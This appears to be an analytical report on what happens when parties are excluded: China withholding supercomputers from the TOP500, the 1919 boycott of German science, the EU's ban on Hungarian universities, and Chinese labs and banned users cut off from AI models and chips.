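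The upgrade of Tianhe-2 was more clearly a reaction to the restrictions. Its operators had planned to install newer Intel coprocessors, which do much of the heavy arithmetic. After the embargo they used Chinese ones instead, raising the machine's theoretical peak from 54.9 to about 95 petaflops. Feldman (2017) reports that the details became public at an international forum that September.

In June 2019 the United States added the Jiangnan Institute, the computer maker Sugon and three chip companies linked to Sugon to its Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) identified Jiangnan, Sugon and NUDT as the three organisations leading China's effort to build exascale computers, which perform at least a quintillion (10¹⁸) calculations a second. It also accused NUDT of buying goods under another name, using four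 addresses that were not on the list. US officials had foreseen this kind of evasion in 2015, when they declined to give advance notice of the listings partly because the targets might set up aliases and change addresses.

The United States listed seven more organisations in April 2021, including three chip designers and the national supercomputing centres in Wuxi and Shenzhen. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she wanted to prevent China from using American technology for military modernisation. A centre that might have changed its conduct had little assurance that doing so would get it removed from the list. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), the committee of US agencies in charge can add a name by majority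 vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

### When the largest machines disappeared

Accounts of when China stopped submitting differ by up to seven years. *ISC'26 recap*, Lockwood's (2026) report on that year's supercomputing conference in Hamburg, gives 2016, and the trade site insideHPC gives 2017. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* gives around 2021, and Reuters gives 2023.

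Much of the disagreement is probably about which machines count. TaihuLight, in 2016, was the last new Chinese machine to reach first place before the long absence, but 2016 is too early for a complete stop. The upgraded Tianhe-2 was on the list in 2022, and its operators had only announced the upgrade in late 2017. Reuters' date of 2023 may fit smaller or commercial machines, but it is too late for the big research centres. In mid-2022 a Chinese scientist involved in the work said that submissions had already "halted indefinitely", according to the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*.

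The first large machines that China is known to have kept off the Top500 list were its exascale computers. Outsiders believe that one was running by 2021 and at least three a few years later. The South China Morning Post identifies the three prototypes as a new Sunway, Tianhe-3 and a Sugon machine. They were built by the groups that the United States had named as exascale leaders in 2019, so China began withholding its fastest machines after that year's restrictions, not after those of 2015.

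### The evidence on motive

The scientist who spoke in 2022 asked not to be named and blamed "trade frictions" with the United States. By then Washington had listed at least 12 Chinese organisations connected with supercomputing.

Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who co-founded the TOP500 list of supercomputers, visited Beijing in 2023. Ling's *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries* reports his speculation that a Chinese machine in first place might provoke the United States into restricting technology further. In 2024, Dongarra told the *Wall Street Journal* that Chinese colleagues had said they were not permitted to submit machines to the list. This suggests that someone above the researchers made the decision, but it does not explain why, and no Chinese official seems to have done so publicly.

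China's own ranking of its top 100 machines is also consistent with deliberate concealment. insideHPC found that the first entry gave no name or location, only the description "supercomputing center host system", a processor type and a score of 620 petaflops, enough for fifth place on the TOP500 at the time. The list omitted the exascale machines. Its compilers evidently wanted to credit Chinese engineers without telling foreigners who owned the top machine.

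At the Hamburg conference in 2026, James Lin, who helps run the computing centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, showed a slide matching Chinese machines on the TOP500 with institutions on the Entity List. Lockwood concludes that the United States in effect used the ranking to choose its targets. But the same overlap would exist if the centres with the biggest machines also did the most military work. Appearing on the TOP500 cannot have been enough to bring on a ban, because China had 202 machines on it in 2017 and Washington had put only a dozen or so organisations on the Entity List by 2022. Some of those organisations were chip designers with no machine to enter in the ranking.

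Chinese officials could still have reasonably feared publicity, because proof of a new capability can lead to new export controls even though owning a fast computer breaks no rule. NUDT and Sugon were already on the Entity List, but when the US listed three more chip designers in 2021, it showed that both could still lose more.

### Other explanations

The machines may do secret military work, but that alone would not explain the change. China entered Tianhe-2 in the public rankings while the United States suspected it was used for nuclear work. It also entered TaihuLight, whose chips came from an institute that US officials said belonged to the Chinese army. The United States enters El Capitan, which it uses to maintain its nuclear weapons. Publishing a Linpack score reveals little about what else a machine does. But China may have become more secretive about military computing in general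 after 2017, regardless of what the United States did.

Another possibility is that the exascale machines performed badly. Peak speed is calculated from the number and speed of the processors, but Linpack requires the whole machine to work together for hours, so the operator of an unreliable machine might prefer not to run it. Dongarra said in 2023 that the Chinese had not run the benchmarks. But Chinese teams' papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for large-scale computing, described scientific work on the Sunway and Tianhe-3 machines that would have been difficult if the machines barely worked. The papers do not prove that either machine would have come first on Linpack.

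The concealment was partial. Foreign specialists knew that the machines existed and roughly how they were built, but they lacked a comparable measurement. That can still matter to a government. Jimmy Goodrich, an American technology policy analyst, told the *Wall Street Journal* that a slight lead in supercomputing can significantly affect military capability. Fear of further restrictions remains the best explanation for the missing measurement, mainly because it accounts for both the timing and the anonymous entries, but the evidence for it comes from one unnamed scientist and from what colleagues told Dongarra.

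### LineShine

On 23 June 2026 a previously unlisted machine called LineShine, at the national centre in Shenzhen, entered the TOP500 in first place with 2.198 exaflops, ahead of El Capitan's 1.809. LineShine solved 37,647,359 equations in the Linpack test, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026), and Lockwood reports that the run took 16,181 seconds, or about four and a half hours. Solving n equations takes about 2n³/3 arithmetic operations, and dividing that number by the run time gives the published score.

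The TOP500 credits the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center with building the machine. The US rule of April 2021 gives that name as an alias of the Shenzhen national centre, so an organisation under US restrictions built the world's top-ranked computer, and the TOP500 accepted its entry. Work on the hardware began in 2023, two years after the rule.

LineShine uses only general-purpose processors, called LX2, and none of the graphics chips that most leading machines rely on. It came fourth on a test closer to AI work. Reuters attributes its lack of advanced AI chips to US controls on the tools for making them. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* describes the processors as domestically designed, but the builders have not disclosed who made them or how. Peddie attributes them to Huawei in *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs*.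 Lockwood found Huawei's mathematical software on the machine, which supports that attribution but does not prove it. Tom's Hardware considers SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, the obvious candidate to have made the processors, but only by elimination. Lockwood thinks that some of the manufacturing or assembly may have relied on foreign plants.

Lu Yutong, the chief designer, told the Hamburg conference that LineShine was open to international collaboration, and Lockwood met a researcher from outside China who was already using it. Dongarra heard during a visit to China that the designers felt free to submit a score because the machine had received no government money. The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* gives the same explanation. That is odd for a machine in a national centre, and nobody has named the funder. Lockwood also heard that the designers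 had to fight officials for permission. If that is right, the machine was not wholly outside the state's control, and the researchers wanted openness more than their government did.

### Did independence end the concealment?

| Machine | Processors | TOP500 |
|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 (2013) | Intel | Entered |
| TaihuLight (2016) | Chinese | Entered |
| Upgraded Tianhe-2 (from 2017) | Intel and Chinese | Entered |
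| New Sunway and Tianhe-3 (about 2021) | Chinese | Not entered |
| LineShine (2026) | Chinese design, maker undisclosed | Entered |

Tom's Hardware argues that a machine with an all-Chinese design leaves Washington nothing to cut off, so its owners can safely reveal it. That fits TaihuLight and LineShine but not the machines between them, which also used Chinese processors but were kept secret. Perhaps those machines still needed foreign factories and LineShine does not, but this is impossible to check while LineShine's manufacturer remains secret. Its builders revealed its speed but withheld the facts that would be most useful to anyone drafting new export controls, and this secrecy suggests that they still have a supplier to protect.

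Disclosure also carried some risk. After the June ranking, Goodrich called for stronger American controls on exporting general-purpose processors to China and on making them for the Chinese market. He suspected that China had published the result to convince the world that export controls are useless. Lin's slides in Hamburg listed international recognition for Chinese engineers among the benefits. Any of these motives could have persuaded officials to make an exception, whether or not the machine was fully independent.

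The next list, in November 2026, included no other big Chinese system (TOP500, 2026). China had 18 machines on it and the United States 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). If independence were enough to end concealment, the new Sunway and Tianhe-3 should have appeared too, unless their owners thought them no longer worth entering. Their absence fits better with a rule that keeps state-funded machines off the list. The one small sign of a wider return was a new entry from China Telecom, reported in ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). It uses processors from Hygon, a Sugon affiliate that the United States added to its Entity List in 2019. Hygon's chips had last appeared in the TOP500 in November 2018.

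China's record alone is enough to show that independence and concealment don't always go together, since the country has published machines with Intel chips and hidden machines with its own. That record cannot establish why officials allowed LineShine to be listed, because the chips, the funding and the designers' lobbying may all have mattered. A large state-funded machine on a later list would be evidence against the funding explanation.

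Chinese centres will have little influence over how the ranking develops. Lockwood reports that the TOP500 is moving to a section of the Association for Computing Machinery, where it will be governed by a group with members from the United States, Europe, Japan and the Middle East but none from China.

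## Do the excluded return when the ban is lifted?

Excluded parties do not always return when a ban ends. Germany's scientific academies turned down an invitation in 1926, after seven years of exclusion, and the West German ones did not join until 1952. Hungarian universities, which the EU barred from new grants in December 2022, applied for European money before their ban ended. The EU had told Hungary what it must change, while the organisers of the earlier boycott never gave the Germans any terms for returning.

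### The boycott of 1919

Before the First World War, German scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, according to *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018). In October 1914, 93 prominent Germans, including the physicist Max Planck and the chemist Fritz Haber, signed a manifesto denying that their army had committed atrocities in Belgium. Haber later led Germany's work on poison gas. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted scientists from Germany and its allies to punish them for helping the war effort. French and American chemists had also worked on gas, so weapons research alone cannot explain the boycott.

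The Allies first considered a conditional ban on the Central Powers. In October 1918, Allied delegates met in London to plan a new scientific organisation. According to *Hendrik Lorentz, Robert Millikan, and interwar reconciliation* (van Delft, 2022), the American and British delegates wanted to admit the Central Powers eventually if they openly rejected the political actions that had led to the war. The Belgian and French delegates, whose countries Germany had invaded, insisted on exclusion and got their way. When the International Research Council (IRC) began work in July 1919, its bylaws excluded the Central Powers and did not say how they could gain admission. The ban reached many fields because the international unions for astronomy, chemistry and other disciplines belonged to the IRC.

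The rule applied regardless of what individual scientists had done. Planck had publicly qualified his support for the manifesto in 1916, and Albert Einstein had opposed the war from the start, but the Berlin academy to which both belonged stayed out. The organisers of the 1921 Solvay Conference, a prestigious physics meeting in Brussels, invited Einstein but no other physicist from Germany.

Scientists from neutral countries led the effort to end the ban. In July 1922, Swedish delegates to the IRC proposed treating the Germans more leniently, and the French and Belgians shouted "Never!" Two years later, American delegates at a mathematics meeting in Toronto moved to lift the ban. Britain, Italy, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland supported them, but the IRC's regulations barred the motion.

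In July 1925, the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz defended a joint Dutch and Danish motion to admit Germany. Most of the delegates voted for it, but changing the bylaws required two thirds of all member countries, including those that had not come. So many were absent that even a unanimous vote of those present would have failed. The American astronomer George Hale, who had first proposed the IRC, feared that the dispute would destroy it. An extraordinary meeting lifted the ban in June 1926. Germany had conceded nothing to the IRC, but the IRC's members no longer agreed about the ban.

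### The German refusal

The IRC immediately invited Germany, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria to join. The German academies declined, although their government expressly wanted them to accept. Many German professors had already responded to the boycott with a counter-boycott, and van Delft attributes the academies' refusal to pride. Lorentz tried to arrange a small meeting to persuade them, but the Germans would not go to Geneva. He offered to hold it in his home town, Haarlem, but a German official who had helped plan it then pulled out. The matter was still unsettled when Lorentz died in February 1928. The West German academies did not join the IRC's successor until 1952, and the East German academies did not join until 1961.

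Individual scientists returned much sooner. Planck and Werner Heisenberg attended the Solvay Conference of 1927, and David Hilbert led a large German group to the mathematicians' congress in Bologna in 1928, although some of his colleagues wanted to stay away. The California Institute of Technology invited Einstein, Heisenberg and other leading German physicists to visit. The counter-boycott therefore probably reduced Germany's influence in international organisations more than it reduced German scientists' contact with foreigners.

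### What the split cost both sides

Iaria and colleagues measured what scientists lost when the war and the boycott divided them into two camps. They compiled censuses of the world's university scientists in 1900 and 1914 from more than 60,000 entries in a directory of professors. They also collected the papers, and the references in them, that 160 leading journals published between 1900 and 1930.

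They first found that, after 1914, the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by 0.22 relative to the share going to recent research from home, a drop of about 85%. Citations to the enemy's prewar research did not fall disproportionately, so scientists had probably lost track of what the other side was doing. If they had been reading enemy papers and leaving them out of their references for political reasons, they should also have stopped citing the older work.

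To find out whether this made scientists less productive, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied on different countries' research. Before the war, biochemists in the United States drew heavily on leading work from the enemy camp, while American biologists drew on work from home. Both groups lived through the same war in the same country, so the effect of losing foreign research should appear in the difference between their changes in output:

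(biochemists after 1914 − biochemists before) − (biologists after 1914 − biologists before).

Iaria and colleagues made this kind of comparison across many fields and countries. Their results imply that American biochemists published about 30% fewer papers a year after 1914, relative to American biologists. Scientists who had relied on the other camp also did less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

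Output fell at least twice as much among scientists who had relied on the most cited 1% of papers as among those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. The more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the less productive half.

The American biochemists belonged to the camp that imposed the boycott, so it also hurt the side that imposed it. But the study does not show how much of the damage on either side the boycott caused, because both the 85% and the 30% compare the years before 1914 with the years after. For the first four years of the later period, the war delayed foreign journals and stopped most international conferences.

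Iaria and colleagues ruled out several other effects of the war. They allowed for changes that affected a whole field or camp, checked more than 6,500 obituaries to see whether some groups had died at higher rates, and repeated the analysis without chemists, who had done the most weapons work. These checks support the view that losing access to foreign research did the harm, but they cannot separate access lost through the war from access lost through the boycott.

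The boycott was also a narrower barrier than the war. It kept Germans out of organisations and meetings, but an American biochemist could subscribe to a German journal again once the war was over. Inflation in the early 1920s also made foreign journals very expensive for German libraries. That would have done the most harm to fields that depended on foreign research, so the harm could look like an effect of the boycott.

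### Secret weapons work in the Soviet Union

The German army did take some of its research underground in the 1920s, but it was responding to the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles. The treaty barred Germany from having an air force, tanks or poison gas, and Allied inspectors looked for violations in Germany until early 1927. The army therefore moved some forbidden work to the Soviet Union, which was also diplomatically isolated. It trained pilots and tested aircraft at Lipetsk from 1925, and added a tank school and a chemical weapons test site in the late 1920s. The cooperation ended in 1933, after Hitler came to power.

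The timing suggests that exclusion from congresses did not drive this work. The IRC lifted its ban in June 1926, before the gas site and the tank school had opened. Poison gas would also have remained illegal in Germany even if German chemists had been invited to congresses.

The boycott may have encouraged German scholars to seek out Soviet colleagues, but they did so openly. Planck, for example, attended the Russian academy's bicentenary in 1925. The secret sites are better evidence about the effect of inspections, because the army moved its work to a place the inspectors could not enter.

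### The terms the EU gave Hungary

In April 2022 the European Commission formally notified Hungary of problems that put EU money at risk, including weak competition for public contracts, poor prosecution of corruption, and conflicts of interest in the foundations that ran many universities. Hungary disputed the findings but offered 17 remedies, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2506* (2022). That autumn Hungary's parliament passed laws that created an Integrity Authority to watch over EU funds and extended the rules on procurement and conflicts of interest to the foundations.

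The threat therefore produced some results before any penalty took effect. The Council gave Hungary credit for them by suspending 55% of the money committed to three regional development programmes instead of the 65% the Commission had proposed. The Council still objected to politicians on the foundations' boards, so it barred the 21 universities from new grants under Horizon Europe and Erasmus+, the EU's student exchange programme.

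The Council assessed most of the remedies together but the one for the foundations separately. Orbán's government could therefore have got the universities readmitted by fixing the rules for their boards, without doing anything more about procurement or prosecutors.

Hungary made one attempt to satisfy the Commission. In October 2024, Eunews (2024) reported that Hungary had decided to change its law. The resulting act, *Act CXXX of 2018 amending Act IX of 2021* (Nemzeti Jogszabálytár, 2024), required board members to be independent and impartial, and required the State Audit Office to check each of them for conflicts of interest. The Commission rejected the act in December 2024 and specified what else Hungary needed to change. PubAffairs Bruxelles notes that Hungary could submit new remedies at any time.

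### Hungarian money in place of European money

The Hungarian government tried to make up for the lost grants. The state research office, NKFIH, said the government would not let "Brussels" put Hungarian researchers and students at a disadvantage, and announced a research support fund of HUF 5 billion (about €13 million). The HU-rizont programme (HU-Horizon in English) paid for international research projects. Pannónia, with about HUF 10 billion (some €25 million) a year, gave students and staff grants to go abroad in place of Erasmus+.

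A government guarantee fund also supported banned universities that joined Horizon Europe projects as associated partners. This status let them work in a project without receiving EU money, according to NKFIH's *All Hungarian universities are back in Horizon Europe!* (2026). Unlike the messaging system that Russia's central bank built to do without SWIFT, the fund helped Hungarian researchers stay in the shared programme. It probably made returning easier, because those who had kept working with their European partners did not have to find new ones.

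Tamas Ruppert, co-chair of the Hungarian Young Academy, says in Science|Business' *Commission unlocks Erasmus cash* that some collaborations broke down, project coordinators became reluctant to involve Hungarians, and young scientists had to explain repeatedly that the problem was their institution, not the quality of their work. Researchers also missed out on small networking grants, which are often a young scientist's first way into European projects.

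The other co-chair, Bernadette Kun, wants European partners to be told clearly that working with Hungarian institutions is safe. She and Ruppert speak of Hungarian partners in general, which suggests that some coordinators also avoided universities the EU had not banned. That would be over-compliance, as with Russian banks that nobody had sanctioned. Neither gives numbers, so it is unclear how common this was. If it was common, comparing banned and eligible universities would understate the harm, as the same kind of comparison does for banks.

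### The election and the repeal

Péter Magyar's party defeated Orbán's in April 2026. The size of its victory mattered because changing the rules of the university foundations required a two-thirds majority in parliament. History News Network's *Hungary Transfers 11 Universities to Foundations Led by Orban Allies* reports that Orbán's government set this requirement in 2021, when it moved universities to the foundations. Critics warned at the time that Orbán's allies could keep control of the universities even if he lost power.

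Orbán had a two-thirds majority throughout the ban, so he could have complied at any time, whereas a new government with a narrow majority might have been unable to. On 15 June, parliament passed a constitutional amendment that made it possible to dissolve the foundations. It received 135 votes, according to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament adopts amendment to Fundamental Law* (2026), two more than it needed.

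In late May, Magyar agreed with the Commission on terms for releasing €16.4 billion in frozen funds. Science|Business reports that the deal left out Horizon Europe because the Commission expected Hungary to phase out the foundations first. The government set 1 August 2027 as the date for abolishing the foundations that ran universities (Palotás, 2026, *Lépésről lépésre írta le a kormány, hogyan fognak megszűnni a kekvák*). The state will take back the assets it gave to these and similar foundations, worth roughly HUF 3 trillion according to CMS's *Hungary strengthens transparency and anti-corruption in bid for EU funds*.

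Meanwhile, the government replaced the board members. It invited applications, and university senates helped assess the candidates, as Times Higher Education's *Hungary begins revamping university boards to unlock EU funding* reports. More than 1,200 applications came in for 168 seats. By the end of August, 98% of the members were new, according to education ministry figures in Palotás (2026), *98 százalékban lecserélődtek a kekvák testületeinek tagjai*.

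Hungary notified the Commission of its reforms on 9 September. Two weeks later the Commission was satisfied with the changes on conflicts of interest, procurement, corruption and prosecution, and proposed ending the 2022 measures. The reforms include a stronger Integrity Authority, fuller declarations of officials' assets, and more power for courts to review prosecutors' decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU considers restoring €4.2b funding as Hungary claims rule of law progress*, 2026). Hungary also joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates crimes against the EU budget.

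The Council repealed its decision on 13 October, and the universities became eligible for new grants the next day. The foundations were not due to be abolished for more than nine months, so the EU did not wait for that after all.

### Did exclusion cause the reforms?

The penalties did not make Orbán give up control of the university boards, even when refusing was expensive. Under EU rules, suspended regional funds began to expire if Hungary did not deal with the problems within two years. Portfolio's *Hungarian model-changed universities remain outside of the Erasmus and Horizon programmes* (2024) warned that the country could lose €1.1 billion by the end of 2024. In October 2026, only €4.2 billion of the original €6.3 billion in suspended funds remained for the EU to release. Most of the rest had presumably expired. Orbán's government was willing to lose that much money, so it was unlikely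 to give in for research grants.

Magyar's government needed much less persuading. It made recovering the suspended funds a priority, according to Xinhua's *EU Commission proposes unlocking 4.2 billion euros in frozen funds for Hungary* (2026), and its own politicians criticised the foundations in parliament as opaque and unaccountable. Balázs Hankó, a member of Orbán's party, replied that the Commission had never asked Hungary to abolish them, according to Palotás's *Hankó Balázs szerint a kekva-modell felszámolásával a kormány ”kiáll az egyetemek mögül* (2026). He was right about the 2022 decision, which objected to conflicts of interest and not to the foundations themselves. But the May 2026 deal did depend on phasing them out, according to Times Higher Education. Even so, the new government would probably have removed Orbán's allies from the boards without EU pressure.

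Exclusion may have helped Magyar win, because the frozen funds gave his party a way to show voters what corruption cost them. DT Europe quotes a politician from the new government's side, who said the EU's demands had been public all along while Orbán's government blamed the freeze on disputes over migration and Ukraine. But research and exchange grants were a small part of the frozen money, and nobody has shown that the university ban changed the result.

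Even the new government gave the universities a lower priority than the larger funds. In July, diplomats said that Hungary had already met the conditions for returning to Erasmus+ (Zsiros, 2026, *Hungary risks missing early Erasmus+ return despite EU promises*). But the government planned to wait until the end of August to submit the evidence with a broader package of 27 reforms. The EU could have lifted the ban over the summer if the government had submitted the evidence earlier, but instead students missed the start of the academic year.

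The ban on the universities therefore seems to have ended mainly because an election changed the government. The EU's conditions did help end the dispute sooner, because the new government already knew what it had to change. The universities were eligible again six months after the vote.

### Why the universities returned and the academies did not

The 21 universities had applied for their 2026 Erasmus+ grants during the ban, so the money was available once the ban was lifted. *Magyarország ismét teljes körű résztvevője az Erasmus+ programnak* (Gazda, 2026) reports that regular student exchanges can restart in the second semester of 2026–27. Loretta Huszák, a lecturer at Corvinus University in Budapest, had expected them to restart no earlier than the following academic year.

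Research will recover more slowly. The universities can now join new Horizon Europe projects as full members, but if they joined existing projects, the current partners would have to give up some of their money, because the total grant cannot grow. István Kenesei, a member of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, points out that researchers also need time to form new consortia. The ban lasted nearly four of Horizon Europe's seven years, and the programme ends in 2027.

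Hungary's dispute with the EU ended when the Commission confirmed that the government had met the conditions. The German academies were never given conditions to meet, so no agreed settlement preceded the 1926 invitation. The IRC had reversed its position, but the Germans could still feel wronged. CERN's break with Russia carries a similar risk because CERN has not said what Russia would have to do to return.

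The German academies also had less to gain from returning than the Hungarian universities did. German physicists did some of the most important work in quantum mechanics in 1925, while the boycott was still in force, and a national research fund founded in 1920 helped pay for German science. The IRC could offer the academies committee seats and a role in organising congresses. Horizon Europe offered Hungarian universities grants and partners across the continent, which a small national fund could not replace.

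Partly out of national pride, German professors refused to rejoin even though their government wanted to. In Hungary, national pride contributed to the government's defiance, while the universities wanted to get back in. The University of Debrecen took the Council to court, but the court refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case. Hungarian voters could replace their government, but members of the German academies held their places for life, so many of those the boycott had insulted were still there to answer the invitation.

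## What happens when AI developers or users are cut off from models and compute?

A user who loses access to the best commercial AI models can switch to the best open-weight models, which are roughly three to seven months behind. A developer who loses access to advanced chips has a much worse alternative. US export controls, which were meant to deny China a capability rather than punish a violation, have left Chinese companies with far less computing power than their American rivals, though Chinese laboratories have kept publishing strong models.

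### Accounts, countries and owners

A hosted model runs on computers its developer controls, and customers reach it through an account. The developer can see their requests and close an account at any time. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, exclude customers for conduct, closing accounts for misuse such as fraud or hacking. They also refuse service to whole countries. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that OpenAI's products are unavailable in China, and that this has spurred Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu to develop their own.

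Anthropic's terms also barred China, but *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledged that some companies kept using its services through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic therefore extended the ban to organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in the barred regions, wherever they operate. It argued that governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or help intelligence services. According to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), no major US AI company had publicly excluded customers by ownership before, and the change could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A company willing to risk that much revenue is probably serious about enforcement, but a Chinese-owned customer can regain access only by changing its owners.

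In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its top models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide, so Americans lost access too. The government soon lifted the order, and access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

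The interruption was short, but it affected customers who had broken no rules. A foreign company that depends on an American model now has a reason to keep a downloadable one in reserve, which would weaken any later threat to cut off access.

### Did Chinese laboratories copy Claude?

The best evidence of how excluded users respond comes from companies that seem to have returned under other names. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic believes the laboratories were distilling Claude, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic objected that these laboratories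 had distilled Claude against its terms and from a country it does not serve.

OpenAI made a similar accusation that month, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around restrictions on access to OpenAI's models and were systematically collecting the models' outputs, according to the law and policy site Just Security. None of the three laboratories had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

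Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and only they hold the account records. Their reports agree about DeepSeek, which makes an innocent explanation less likely, but the number of exchanges does not show how much the copied outputs improved anyone's model. Outsiders cannot determine that from published models either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full description of its training data.

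If the accusations are right, the three laboratories evaded the ban, which suggests that they had nothing as good of their own. The case also shows that a ban does little to deter someone it already covers, since a Chinese laboratory caught with a fraudulent account loses only an account it was not entitled to.

Individuals banned for misuse are harder to track. A company can count the banned users it catches returning, but it can't distinguish those who gave up from those who switched to a downloaded model, because both groups stop appearing on its service. A large number of closed accounts therefore indicates active enforcement, but it isn't evidence that bans deter misuse.

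### What a banned user can download

Banned users can turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. How much a ban hurts them depends on how far those models trail closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this gap in time by finding, for each open-weight model, the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score on an index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, a level that the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

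Other measures of how far open models lag give different results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses its own index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a version of that index to cybersecurity. Mozilla compares the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them with unpublished questions.

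| Measure | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Progress index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task completed | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

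The lags for public and private benchmarks come from the same post, so comparing them is informative. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident, but can hardly do so for questions they have never seen. Open-weight models may therefore be somewhat further behind in practice than the shorter lags suggest. Raschka notes that companies may also have stronger unreleased models, but ordinary customers have no access to those even before a ban.

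It is unclear whether the gap is closing. The LessWrong post found that it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind on release, about twice Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days. The gap also widens between releases. Kimi's lag grew from 64 to 93 days in the 29 days after its weights were released, because no better model had replaced it.

Being a few months behind the best models matters much more to some users than to others. A start-up selling an AI coding tool may lose customers if its rivals have a better model, while someone who writes fraudulent emails can probably manage with a model from last spring. Price is not much of an obstacle to using open models either, since Mozilla put the price of the best one at 60% of the leading closed model's in September 2026.

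An open-weight model can even be the better choice for someone with harmful plans. Its developer has no account to close and cannot see what a user does with a private copy, and the user may be able to remove its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compared open-weight models with the leading models on hacking tasks. It warned that defenders "have a short window to prepare" before today's best cyber abilities become available without the same safeguards, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Banning a hacker from a hosted model may therefore delay an attack by half a year but remove the company's best chance of noticing it.

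The largest open-weight models are still hard to run. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, too many for a home computer, so most people who want it must rent a server or pay a company that hosts it. That company can also refuse customers, but many companies can host the same model, and a banned user needs only one that doesn't vet its customers. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban on new releases could gradually make open-weight models a worse alternative, but nobody can recall the copies people already have.

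### Chips made in China

Chips are harder to replace because a country must manufacture them, buy them or rent time on someone else's. The United States has gradually tightened its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm says the aim is to limit the computing power Chinese companies can obtain to develop and run the most advanced models, for military or civilian use. The rules depend mainly on where a company has its headquarters.

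The controls have done a good deal to deny China computing power. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia, the American market leader. Huawei's main chip for the year has roughly a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei would add only about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

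Somala and Bye trace much of Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to manufacturing. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's Taiwanese supplier, because US controls restrict sales to China of the machines that print the finest patterns. China probably won't have its own versions of these machines until after 2030. Huawei is trying to compensate by making bigger chips and connecting up to 8,192 of them in one system, but Somala and Bye still expect it to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

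Evidence from one Chinese data centre is consistent with this. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. It works out the site's power capacity from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then uses Huawei's sales to estimate which chips would fill the buildings. It estimates that the site's computing power would equal that of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022. The uncertainty is large (36,000 to 141,000), but even the top of that range is far below the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, which has about 14 times Horinger's estimated capacity.

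China is nevertheless replacing some Nvidia chips with domestic ones. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). American controls are only part of the cause, because Beijing is also trying to reduce its companies' reliance on US chips. Market shares also don't measure China's total computing power, and Huawei's share could rise simply because Nvidia sold less.

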